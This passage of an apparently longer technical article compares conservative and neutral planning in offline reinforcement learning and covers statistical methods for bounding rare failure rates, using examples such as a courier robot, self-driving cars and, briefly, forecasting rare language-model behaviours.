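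When a planner fits a model to the data and searches it for the best policy, the search can again exploit the model's errors, which Rigter says occur in areas that the data don't cover. In the offline setting, the planner can't try an action that the model overrates, see the bad result and correct the model, so the error stays.

### Penalising uncertain actions

MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the predicted reward of an action when the model is unsure about it:

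penalised reward = r̂(s, a) − λ · U(s, a).

A cautious planner can score each action as r̂ − λU, where r̂ is the predicted reward, U is the uncertainty, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many methods measure U by the disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose one action has r̂ = 10 and U = 0.5, and another has r̂ = 8 and U = 0.1. The planner chooses the first if λ is below 5 and the second if λ is above 5.

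If the states are few enough to count, the penalty can come from a formula. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses

penalty = C · H · log(HSA/δ) / √n,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, δ is the accepted chance of error, C is a constant and n is how often the action appears in the data for that state and step. With 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the penalty is 113/√n. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, yet the penalty stays above 10 until the action has appeared about 130 times. A penalty this large is useful for proofs, but in practice researchers usually tune λ.

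### What pessimism guarantees

Suppose the penalty Γ(a) is at least as large as the error in the estimated value V̂(a) of every action. Let a\* be the best action and â the one with the highest penalised estimate. Then

V(a\*) − V(â) ≤ V(a\*) − [V̂(â) − Γ(â)] ≤ V(a\*) − [V̂(a\*) − Γ(a\*)] ≤ 2Γ(a\*).

A penalised estimate never exceeds the true value, so the chosen action â is worth at least its penalised estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the best action a\*, because the planner chooses the action with the highest penalised estimate. The error for a\* is at most Γ(a\*), so the planner's regret has a limit that depends only on the data about a\*. Without the penalty, the limit is Γ(a\*) + Γ(â), so a single action that the data cover badly can lead to a poor choice.

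A planner is choosing between two routes whose rewards vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 2. Route A has 10,000 recorded trips and route B has 4, so the standard errors of their average rewards are 0.02 and 1. A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty of two standard errors from each average before comparing them. If A is the better route and neither average is off by more than its penalty, the pessimistic planner loses at most 0.08 per trip, while a planner without a penalty could lose up to 2.04.

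Over many steps, the same reasoning applies to the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove that pessimism is close to the best any method can do with a given dataset when the transitions and rewards have a linear structure. The remaining gap is a factor that depends on the horizon and the dimension of the problem.

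Doubling the penalty Γ also doubles the limit on regret, which supports using a penalty just large enough to cover the likely error. The limit is not very useful if the data barely include the best action, a\*, because Γ(a\*) is then large.

### Why optimism can be just as good

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study the one-step version of the problem, a bandit, in which the planner picks one of several actions using fixed data. They consider rules that adjust each action's average by some multiple of its uncertainty. Pessimistic rules subtract, optimistic ones add, and a neutral rule leaves the average alone. They prove that all of these rules are minimax optimal, meaning that none has a better worst case than the others. (Results of this kind ignore constant factors.)

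The two routes show why. The table gives the largest average regret per trip across all possible differences between the routes, with an adjustment of two standard errors.

| Rule | If B is better | If A is better | Worst case after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1.03 | 0.004 | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 0.17 | 0.17 | 8.5 |
| Optimistic | 0.004 | 1.03 | 51 |

The pessimist's worst-case regret, which occurs when B is good, equals the optimist's, which occurs when B is bad. The neutral rule's is smaller by a constant factor of about six, since four times as many trips on both routes would halve all the regrets. No rule can be best in every case, because always taking B is unbeatable when B is better. Xiao and colleagues prove a formal version of this, showing that no algorithm with fixed data can meet the instance-by-instance standard that researchers use for bandits that learn as they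 go.

To distinguish between the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose a weighted criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best action's value. A simple version for the two routes divides the regret by the standard error of the better route's average, as in the last column. This penalizes missing a good route with four recorded trips much less than missing one with 10,000, so pessimism wins easily.

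*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise finds that, for planning over many steps, its guarantee for a pessimistic algorithm needs as much data as its guarantee for planning with the nominal model. The case for pessimism therefore depends on the weighting. An operator whose data come from skilled drivers can expect the data to cover the best actions well, and so has a good reason to accept the weighting. If the data come from a poor or random policy, the best action may hardly appear in them, and a strong penalty would rule it out.

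### A planner without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, drop the penalty and maximise the average return over a posterior on models. Their method, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), applies the Bayes-adaptive average at a larger scale and gives the policy a memory so it can learn which model is true while it acts.

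The paper's first example is a two-armed bandit. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the data contain only pulls of that arm. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these data vary about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0, so a planner that penalizes this disagreement heavily enough always pulls arm 0. NEUBAY's policy briefly tries arm 1 and then settles on whichever arm looks better.

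Over 100 pulls, a planner that stays with arm 0 earns 50 on average. Another planner pulls arm 1 ten times, keeps pulling it if at least six of those pulls give a reward, and otherwise returns to arm 0. If arm 1's true probability of reward is 0.2, this second planner averages 46.8, about 3 less than staying with arm 0. If the probability is 0.8, it averages 79.1, about 29 more. If every probability is equally likely, it averages 60.2.

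The calculation assumes that the planner can recover from ten bad pulls. If each pull of arm 1 also had a one-in-500 chance of a breakdown with a loss of 1,000, trying the arm would lose 2 per pull on average and could never be worthwhile. A Bayesian planner whose posterior included that breakdown would not pull the arm. But an ensemble trained on data without breakdowns would probably not predict any, so a planner using it would try the arm.

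### Why long simulations help

Moving from the bandit to simulated robots brings back the problem that penalties were meant to solve. Offline methods usually simulate only a few steps with the model and then add a learned estimate Q of all later reward. After H simulated steps, the value estimate is

r̂₁ + γ·r̂₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r̂_H + γ^H · Q.

The learned value function, Q, tends to be too high for actions outside the training data. When a planner adds Q's estimate at the end of a simulation, the discount factor γ shrinks this error as the simulation gets longer. With γ = 0.99, the estimate has 95% of its original weight after five steps, so an overestimate of 50 adds about 48 to the plan's value. After 256 steps, the weight is 8% and the same overestimate adds about 4. Long simulations therefore reduce this source of over-optimism, but they also let the model's prediction errors build up.

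NEUBAY limits those errors by ending a simulation when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the data. It has 100 models and uses a single one throughout each simulation, so the unknowns are treated consistently across steps. It also normalises the signals inside each network, which stops the predicted states from growing out of control. On most of the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of its simulations had a minimum length of between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. When Ni and colleagues stopped simulations at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, the average score on the main benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the method severely overestimated values.

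### Results on 33 datasets

The benchmarks score policies on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy's performance and 100 an expert's. The table compares NEUBAY's average score with that of the best cautious model-based method.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (simulated running and hopping) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (narrower data) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
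| Adroit (a simulated robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY is behind on all four averages, but Ni and colleagues report new best scores on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. The pattern across datasets mostly matches the one in the bandit. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from middling policies with moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets with middling quality and narrow coverage, so cautious methods still do better there. On one of those 15, a hopping robot dataset, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best cautious method scored 110.8.

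The averages also don't show how much NEUBAY's results vary. On one walking dataset, its score of 106.4 beat the previous best of 95.5, but its standard deviation was 23.0 across six training runs, compared with 0.4 for the older method. Someone who will train and deploy only one policy might reasonably choose the older method.

Ni and colleagues also added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its weight, λ. This tests caution more directly than comparing different methods does. They divided the uncertainty by its average in the dataset to make λ comparable across tasks.

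| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit, 3 tasks | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze, 4 tasks | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On the first benchmark, a small penalty doesn't lower the score, but a large one lowers it by over 20 points. The best penalty weight depends on the dataset. The right penalty raised the hopping robot's score from 54.2 to 105.8, and raised the score of another hopper, trained on random data, from 24.5 to 48.2. The two needed different weights. The comparison is also biased towards using no penalty (λ = 0), because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for a planner without one.

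They chose those settings by testing policies in the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible with only a fixed dataset. An operator who can't test λ safely doesn't know whether the penalty will double the score on their task or nearly eliminate it. Ni and colleagues suggest that operators could bring the penalty back for safety-critical uses.

### Wider safety margins

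Average return is a poor measure for a robot that mainly has to avoid collisions. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, varied a safety margin and counted violations. A simulated robot drives to a series of goals on a flat surface with hazards, and its first violation ends the episode. It learns a model and an estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard, using past trajectories that include violations. The planner tries to keep that distance above the safety margin, which is set between 0 and 0.5 metres, at every planned step.

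In the easier task, PointGoal1, violations fell from 57% of episodes with no margin to 7% with a margin of 0.5 metres. The average return was highest, at 1.9, with a margin of 0.1 metres and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 metres. The first 0.1 metres improved both measures because a robot that survives longer can reach more goals. In this setting, the operator gives up some return for safety only when the margin exceeds 0.1 metres.

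PointGoal2 has more hazards and also counts contact with vases as a violation. Violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres, where the average return was negative. Too wide a margin can leave the planner with no acceptable plan. The share of steps on which it found no nearby plan that kept the margin rose from 0% to 26%. On those steps it had nothing safer to switch to, so it carried out a plan that did not keep the margin.

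Each setting had only 30 episodes, so the 95% intervals are wide, at roughly 5% to 30% for the 13% rate and 27% to 61% for the 43% rate. But the other planners Younger tested showed the same pattern, and in five of the six trained models the main planner had its fewest violations with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres. An operator who widens a margin should therefore also check how often the planner can still satisfy it.

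### Budgets in robust tree search

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) varies the radius of an uncertainty set, called the robustness budget, in a gambling game. The player starts with 5 units, bets any amount each round and tries to reach 10. The planner assumed a 60% chance of winning each bet and used budgets from 0.1 to 0.9, while the true chance ranged from 20% to 80%. Small budgets did better when the true chance was 60% or more, and large budgets did better when it was lower. Dam and colleagues consider 0.5 a reasonable compromise.

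They attribute the robust planners' better results to smaller bets that preserve capital, but the arithmetic of the game points the other way.

| True chance of winning a bet | Success, betting all 5 at once | Success, betting 1 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% |

When the odds are poor, a single large bet is the best available strategy, because small bets mean more rounds over which losses tend to build up. A planner that assumes poor odds should therefore bet more at once. The robust planners may well have done better at poor odds for some other reason, but small bets can't explain it.

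Their other main test is Frozen Lake, in which a robot must cross a 4 × 4 grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The robot sometimes slips in a random direction. The budget stayed at 0.5 in this test. The table gives success rates when the true chance of slipping was 30%.

| Slip chance assumed by the planner | Standard planner | Robust planner (Wasserstein set) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 72% |
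| 10% | 41% | 68% |
| 20% | 22% | 45% |
| 30% (correct) | 10% | 32% |

Across these four cases, the standard planner did worst with the correct model and best with the most wrong one. This suggests that its search failed when the model had more randomness, since a thorough search with the true model can't do worse than one with a false model. The robust planner's 22-point lead in the bottom row can't come from hedging against model error, because the model there was correct. In the top row, where the model was badly wrong and the search seems to have worked, robustness made no real difference. Dam and colleagues suggest that robust planning encourages more reliable decisions even when the model is correct, but the experiment can't separate that effect from a flaw in the search.

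### Worst case and average in driving

Filos, Tigas and colleagues compared the two rules more directly in an older study, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). They trained an ensemble of models on one town in a driving simulator and tested it on kinds of road that the training data lacked. Each model scored a plan by how likely an expert driver would be to follow it. The planner then used either one model's score or the highest, average or lowest score in the ensemble.

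| Score used | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Highest | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Lowest (worst case) | 87% | 88% | 42% |

These are success rates over 40 to 70 trials per column, with errors of 6 to 14 points for the last two rows. Planning for the average case and planning for the worst case both did better than trusting one model, but the data don't show which of the two is better.

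Their similarity may come partly from the kind of average used. Filos and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the likelihoods, which amounts to taking a geometric mean. Suppose two models give one plan likelihoods of 0.99 and 0.01, and both give another plan 0.3. The first plan has the higher ordinary average, 0.50 to 0.30, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 0.30 to 0.10. A very low likelihood from a single model can nearly rule out a plan, so the "average" rule was already cautious.

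### What average scores leave out

In these experiments, a little caution often did little harm to performance or even improved it, while a lot of caution usually lowered it. But nearly all of the experiments ran in simulators, and most measured average return or success. Such tests can miss the kind of failure that worries the courier's engineers.

Each of NEUBAY's scores on the first benchmark is an average over 120 episodes, 20 from each of six training runs. A failure that happens once in 500 episodes has a 79% chance of not appearing in those 120. If it appeared once, and that episode scored 0 instead of 100, the average would fall by only 0.8 points. The scale also cannot represent a loss a hundred times larger than a normal reward.

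The courier would look better than it should on the same test. Suppose the short route's true crash rate is 0.005, so that it is worth 5 per trip and the long route is worth 8. Over 120 test trips on the short route, the courier would have a 55% chance of avoiding any crashes and scoring a perfect 10. If that happened, a robot that hedged by taking the long route would appear to have wasted 2 per trip.

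Younger's experiment counts failures, but they happened in at least 7% of episodes, and the training data contained many examples. So we can't use it to decide how wide a margin to leave for a hazard that has never occurred. A penalty that lowers the average score might prevent such failures, or it might be useless against them, like the disagreement penalty in Wang's collision study. To find out, the operator needs an estimate of how often the rare failure happens and a way to provoke it in tests.

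## Estimating failures too rare to observe

The courier's engineers have 1,000 clean trips and want to know how high the crash rate could still be. If the rate is p and the trips are independent, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trips without a failure the limit is 0.003, and after 10,000 it is 0.0003.

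Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials needed to show that a failure rate is below p with confidence c:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

For the courier's break-even rate of 0.002 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 1,497 clean trips. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, use the same formula for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They set the software's age threshold just above the highest estimate for any underage person in the test, so the software is certain to pass. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is.

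The courier's engineers could fool themselves in a similar way. Suppose they adjust the robot after every crash, restart the count, and stop when they get 1,497 clean trips in a row. If the adjustments do nothing and the true crash rate is 0.002 per trip, each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 1,497, and at least one of 14 attempts will more likely than not succeed.

The test also often rejects good routes. A route with a true crash rate of 0.001 is clearly worth taking, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 1,497 trips without a crash. To have a 95% chance of passing, a route would need a crash rate nearly 60 times lower than the break-even rate.

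### How much the prior matters

The 95% limit of 0.003 means that, if the crash rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.003. To calculate that probability, the engineers need a prior. The table compares the flat prior with the Jeffreys prior, which starts from half a pseudo-count for each outcome.

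| | Flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean crash rate after 1,000 clean trips | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| Clean trips before the posterior average favours the short route | 499 | 250 |
| Clean trips before the 95% rule allows the short route | 1,496 | about 960 |

With 100 crashes in 1,000 trips, the two means would be 0.1008 and 0.1004, so the choice of prior would barely matter. With no crashes, the choice does matter, even though neither prior reflects anything the engineers know about the route.

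### The mileage problem for self-driving cars

The best-known calculation of this kind is the RAND Corporation's, from 2016. In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 100 times safer would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

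Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) report in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads. If no one had died in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Even 100 million miles without a death would give a limit nearly three times the human rate.

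Disengagements, in which control passes from the car to the human safety driver, are easier to measure than rare failures because they happen more often, and California and other places have published records of them. Zhao and colleagues argue that disengagements are useful for planning tests but are a poor measure of safety. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and a distracted one can miss a danger that happens to pass without harm. As the car improves, the driver may also pay less attention, so fewer disengagements could partly reflect worse supervision.

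A falling trend is also limited because it describes past versions of the software. An update can make the car more dangerous, and a forecast based on the trend won't reflect the change until the next failure. For the same reason, the courier's engineers should be careful about adding up failure-free trips from before and after an update.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers often know something about a system before they test it, though rarely enough to justify a whole prior. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part they can defend. It has three steps:

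1. State the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0005".
2. Among all the priors that fit those beliefs, find the one that gives the worst answer to the question being asked.
3. Update that prior on the test results and report the answer.

Suppose the courier's engineers have surveyed the short route and are 90% sure that its crash rate is at most 0.0005. They claim to know nothing else. They want to be 95% sure that the rate is at most the break-even rate of 0.002.

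The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and 10% just above 0.002. Of all the rates the engineers consider good, 0.0005 gets the least support from a clean record. Of all the bad rates, the one just above 0.002 is the hardest to rule out, because it is the most likely to produce a clean record by luck. After n clean trips, the probability that the rate is acceptable is therefore at least

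0.9 · 0.9995ⁿ / (0.9 · 0.9995ⁿ + 0.1 · 0.998ⁿ).

This reaches 95% after 498 clean trips. The number depends heavily on the initial belief.

| Prior confidence that the crash rate is at most 0.0005 | Clean trips needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 498 |
| 67% | about 1,500 |
| 50% | 1,961 |
| 10% | 3,424 |

With a prior confidence of about two thirds, the method requires as many trips as the classical test. Even though the method is conservative about the prior, it can therefore require less testing than the classical test if the engineers already had good reason to trust the route.

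*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this to self-driving cars. If a company is 90% sure that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If it is only 10% sure, it needs 476 million miles, compared with 275 million by RAND's method.

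The method's weak point is that the company must be 90% confident, before any test driving, that its car is 100 times safer than a human driver, which means about one death in nine billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that only stops the car, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. If the evidence supported only 70% confidence, the requirement would rise from 69 million to 194 million miles. The method thus replaces some of the driving with a safety argument that someone has to check.

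It also can't support a stricter claim than the one the engineers started with. However many trips the courier makes without a crash, the worst prior still puts the 90% probability at a crash rate of 0.0005, so the engineers can never become 95% sure that the rate is below 0.0004. They would need another defensible belief about lower rates to do that.

### A different question needs a different worst case

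A planner that uses the posterior average needs an upper limit on the mean crash rate, which requires a different worst-case prior from the one in the last example. After 100 clean trips, that two-point prior gives a mean of 0.0006. Moving its bad 10% from a crash rate of 0.002 to about 0.01 raises the mean to 0.0009, the highest value consistent with the same 90% belief. Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another always gives an answer that is too optimistic.

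Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, give a formula for the mean that a robot can use while it works. The engineers state only a probability θ that a catastrophic failure is impossible. The worst prior puts the rest on a single rate q, which has to be high enough to matter and low enough to survive a clean record. The worst q is close to 1/(n + 1), and this leads to

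mean failure rate ≤ (1 − θ)/θ · 1/(n + 1) · (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ ≈ 0.37 · (1 − θ) / (θ · (n + 1)).

If the courier's engineers think there is a 50% chance that the short route has no hazard, the formula gives a limit of 0.00037 after 1,000 clean trips, and the route is worth at least 9.6. If they think the chance is 10%, a numerical search for the worst q gives a limit of 0.0011, so the short route is worth at least 8.9 and the robot should still take it. The formula is simpler but overestimates this limit as 0.0033, which would make the robot take the long route.

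The 2018 paper tested the formula on a simulated underwater robot that turns valves and sometimes enters muddy water. With θ at 90% and data from 49 missions without a catastrophe, the robot estimated the failure probability at 0.000032, about three times the true value of 0.00001. That error seems acceptable for a failure absent from the robot's data. The formula gives no limit when θ is zero, because the data can't limit the estimate without some prior assumption about the route.

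### The next trips, and the first failure

An operator may care more about getting through the next job safely than about the failure rate. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the worst-case probability that software will handle its next m demands without a failure. A demand is an occasion when safety software has to act, such as a fault that requires shutting down a nuclear reactor.

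With a flat prior on the failure rate, the software must handle 4,602 demands without failing to give a 99% probability of handling the next 46. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of failure rate and assumed the worst possible distribution within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,294 and 46,861 demands, depending on where they drew the boundaries. The flat prior's shape within those ranges, which nobody had argued for, had therefore reduced the requirement by at least 34,000 successful demands.

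After one failure, the requirement rises to 9,229 demands under the flat prior and to between 52,320 and 62,567 under the conservative prior. If the engineers have stated their beliefs about only two ranges of failure rate, a single failure can make the worst-case probability zero, however long testing continues. This happens because the worst prior puts all the "good" probability on a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out. To avoid this, the engineers need evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

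The same thing happens with the cars. After one death, supporting a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, even if the company was 90% sure of meeting its goal. The conservative figure is larger because the method assumes that a car's fatality rate could be as low as one in 10¹⁵ miles. The worst-case prior assigns good cars that rate, so a death looks like very strong evidence that the car is bad. If the company could show that even a perfect car would have one death per 10¹² miles, from causes such as burst tyres, the required distance would fall to about 2.2 billion miles.

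After a crash, engineers often fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing. For the courier, a crash just after the 1,497th trip would raise the total number of trips needed for 95% confidence to about 2,370.

All these counts assume that the trips are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that even small correlations between failures can change conservative results significantly. If the robot made its 1,000 trips in one dry week, the engineers have much less evidence than 1,000 independent trips would provide.

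### Carrying evidence into winter

In their 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much testing a car needs in a second city after a clean record in the first. The calculation uses the company's stated probability that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. After 69 million clean miles in the first city, the car needs another 19 million in the second if that probability is 99%, or 170 million if it is 80%.

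The courier's engineers can use the same formula for winter. Suppose they have the 90% belief about the summer route and the 498 clean trips that go with it. They then need about 170 clean winter trips if they are 99% sure that winter is no more dangerous than summer, and about 1,400 if they are 80% sure.

More summer trips can increase the number of winter trips required. With 10,000 clean summer trips and the same 80% confidence, the requirement for winter rises to about 4,500. The worst prior gives some probability to the route being perfectly safe in summer and just past break-even in winter, and a long run of clean summer trips makes that possibility more likely relative to the others. This counterintuitive result follows from how little the engineers have said about winter, so if they are unhappy with it, they should look for evidence about ice.

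### Testing the parts

Engineers can sometimes measure the more common failures of a system's parts instead of waiting for rare failures of the whole system. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW did this for its first system that lets a driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. The alternative is to build the car and then try to prove its safety by road testing alone, which the paper calls the "Approval Trap".

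In their illustrative example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. With a flat prior, their mean failure rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about

(1·2 + 1·3 + 2·3) / 1,002² = 0.000011.

Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

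This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. A camera, a lidar and a radar work differently, but heavy spray could still blind all three. If that happens in one encounter out of 10,000, the failure rate is about 0.00011, roughly ten times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case. Ruling out a shared failure at a rate of 0.00001 would take about 300,000 clean encounters, as many as it would take to test the overall failure rate directly.

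### When the argument is wrong

A calculation that gives a failure rate of one in a million is only as good as its assumptions. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg propose including the chance that the argument itself is faulty:

P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) · P(sound) + P(failure | argument faulty) · P(faulty).

Suppose the chance of a fault is 1%, and the failure rate would be one in a thousand if there is one. The total is

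0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Most of that comes from the second term. If the engineers refined their argument until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about 10 in a million. They would do better to have someone check the argument, or to find a second one that doesn't share its assumptions. If each of two independent arguments has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that both are is one in 10,000, and the total falls to about 1.1 in a million.

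The 1% and the one in a thousand are guesses, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that the argument can't be wrong. The courier's engineers made a similar guess when they gave winter ice a 10% chance. After 10,000 summer trips without a crash, that 10% would still raise the mean crash rate from about 0.0001 to 0.0021, just enough to favour the long route, while a 5% chance would leave the short route ahead. Another 10,000 summer trips would hardly affect the choice.

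### Losses without a known limit

So far the loss from a crash has been fixed at 1,000. In 2009 work on the economics of climate change, Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the size of the worst losses can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

Suppose the logarithm of a loss follows a normal distribution. If the planner knows the distribution's spread, the average loss is finite. If the planner has to estimate the spread from data, a standard prior turns its prediction into a Student's t-distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre. The loss grows exponentially with its logarithm, which is faster than any power, so the average loss is infinite however large the sample. Weitzman applies this result to the danger that consumption falls towards zero, where the harm from each further reduction grows without limit.

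William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result needs both a very heavy tail and a loss with no upper limit. With any finite limit, the average is finite too. But the limit can still matter a great deal. Suppose a crash costs at least 1,000, and the chance that it costs more than x is 1,000/x. If the largest possible loss is B, the average loss per crash is

1,000 · (1 + ln(B / 1,000)).

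The table uses a crash rate of 0.001.

| Largest possible loss | Average loss per crash | Value of the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 3,303 | 6.7 |
| 1 million | 7,908 | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 14,816 | −4.8 |

The robot should switch to the long route once the largest possible loss exceeds about 2,700. Crash records don't help much in choosing that maximum, because a record of 20 crashes has an 82% chance of including no loss above 100,000.

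The reply is right that an infinite average comes from the assumptions, and a courier firm can't lose an infinite amount. But a weaker form of Weitzman's worry still applies, because the average depends on the largest possible loss, which the data barely constrain. If the tail were lighter, so that the chance of a loss above x was (1,000/x)², the average would stay below 2,000 whatever the largest loss was. An auditor should therefore ask what the worst crash would cost and who would bear it, since bankruptcy limits the firm's loss but not the harm to someone the robot hits.

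### Looking for failures

In a simulator, engineers can make rare conditions common and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the robot meets a wet drain cover on one trip in 1,000, and crashes on half of those trips and on no others. The true crash rate is 0.0005. In 1,000 ordinary simulated trips, the engineers would see 0.5 crashes on average. If they put a wet cover into half of the trips instead, they would see about 250 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, with a standard error of about 5% of that figure. Ordinary simulation would need about 670,000 trips for the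 same precision.

The engineers had to know about wet drain covers to do this. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, automate part of the search. Their algorithm fits a cheap statistical model, called a surrogate, to the test results so far and uses it to choose three new tests in each round:

1. One where the surrogate is most uncertain, to find new kinds of failure.
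2. One near the predicted boundary between success and failure.
3. One drawn from the predicted failures, favouring conditions that are common in real use.

At the end, the algorithm estimates the failure rate by weighting the surrogate's predictions by how often each condition occurs.

One test of the algorithm used a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator produced the images, and the algorithm varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. In 999 tests it found 571 failures, where ordinary sampling would have found about six. The estimated failure rate settled at 0.0058 after just over 400 tests.

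Exploration, the first kind of test, finds few failures but can improve the estimate. On a practice problem with two separate failure regions, choosing only tests near the boundary gave an estimate that was off by 94%, apparently because the algorithm kept refining one region. Using all three kinds of test reduced the error to 4%. Exploration alone did nearly as well, although only 4% of its tests were failures, so the number of failures found is a poor guide to the estimate's quality.

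Moss and colleagues stress that their figure depends on the assumed frequency of each condition. They assumed the approach angle was normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. If a detector failed at every angle above 4.5 degrees, its failure rate would be 0.0013. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, it would be 0.0062, nearly five times as high, even though the test results would be the same. The runway study also varied only two conditions, and a search over weather, lighting and airports would be much harder.

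### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem of scale, because a model may answer many thousands of times more queries in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a low but measurable probability even if the behaviour never appears in the test.

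Most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities of failure. The paper finds that these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, because their logarithm follows a power law. This makes it possible to forecast the worst of 100,000 queries from 1,000 test queries, by measuring how the probability rises from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% and extending the trend to the top 0.001%.

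Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million at the top 1% and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking by a third. Under the power law it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten:

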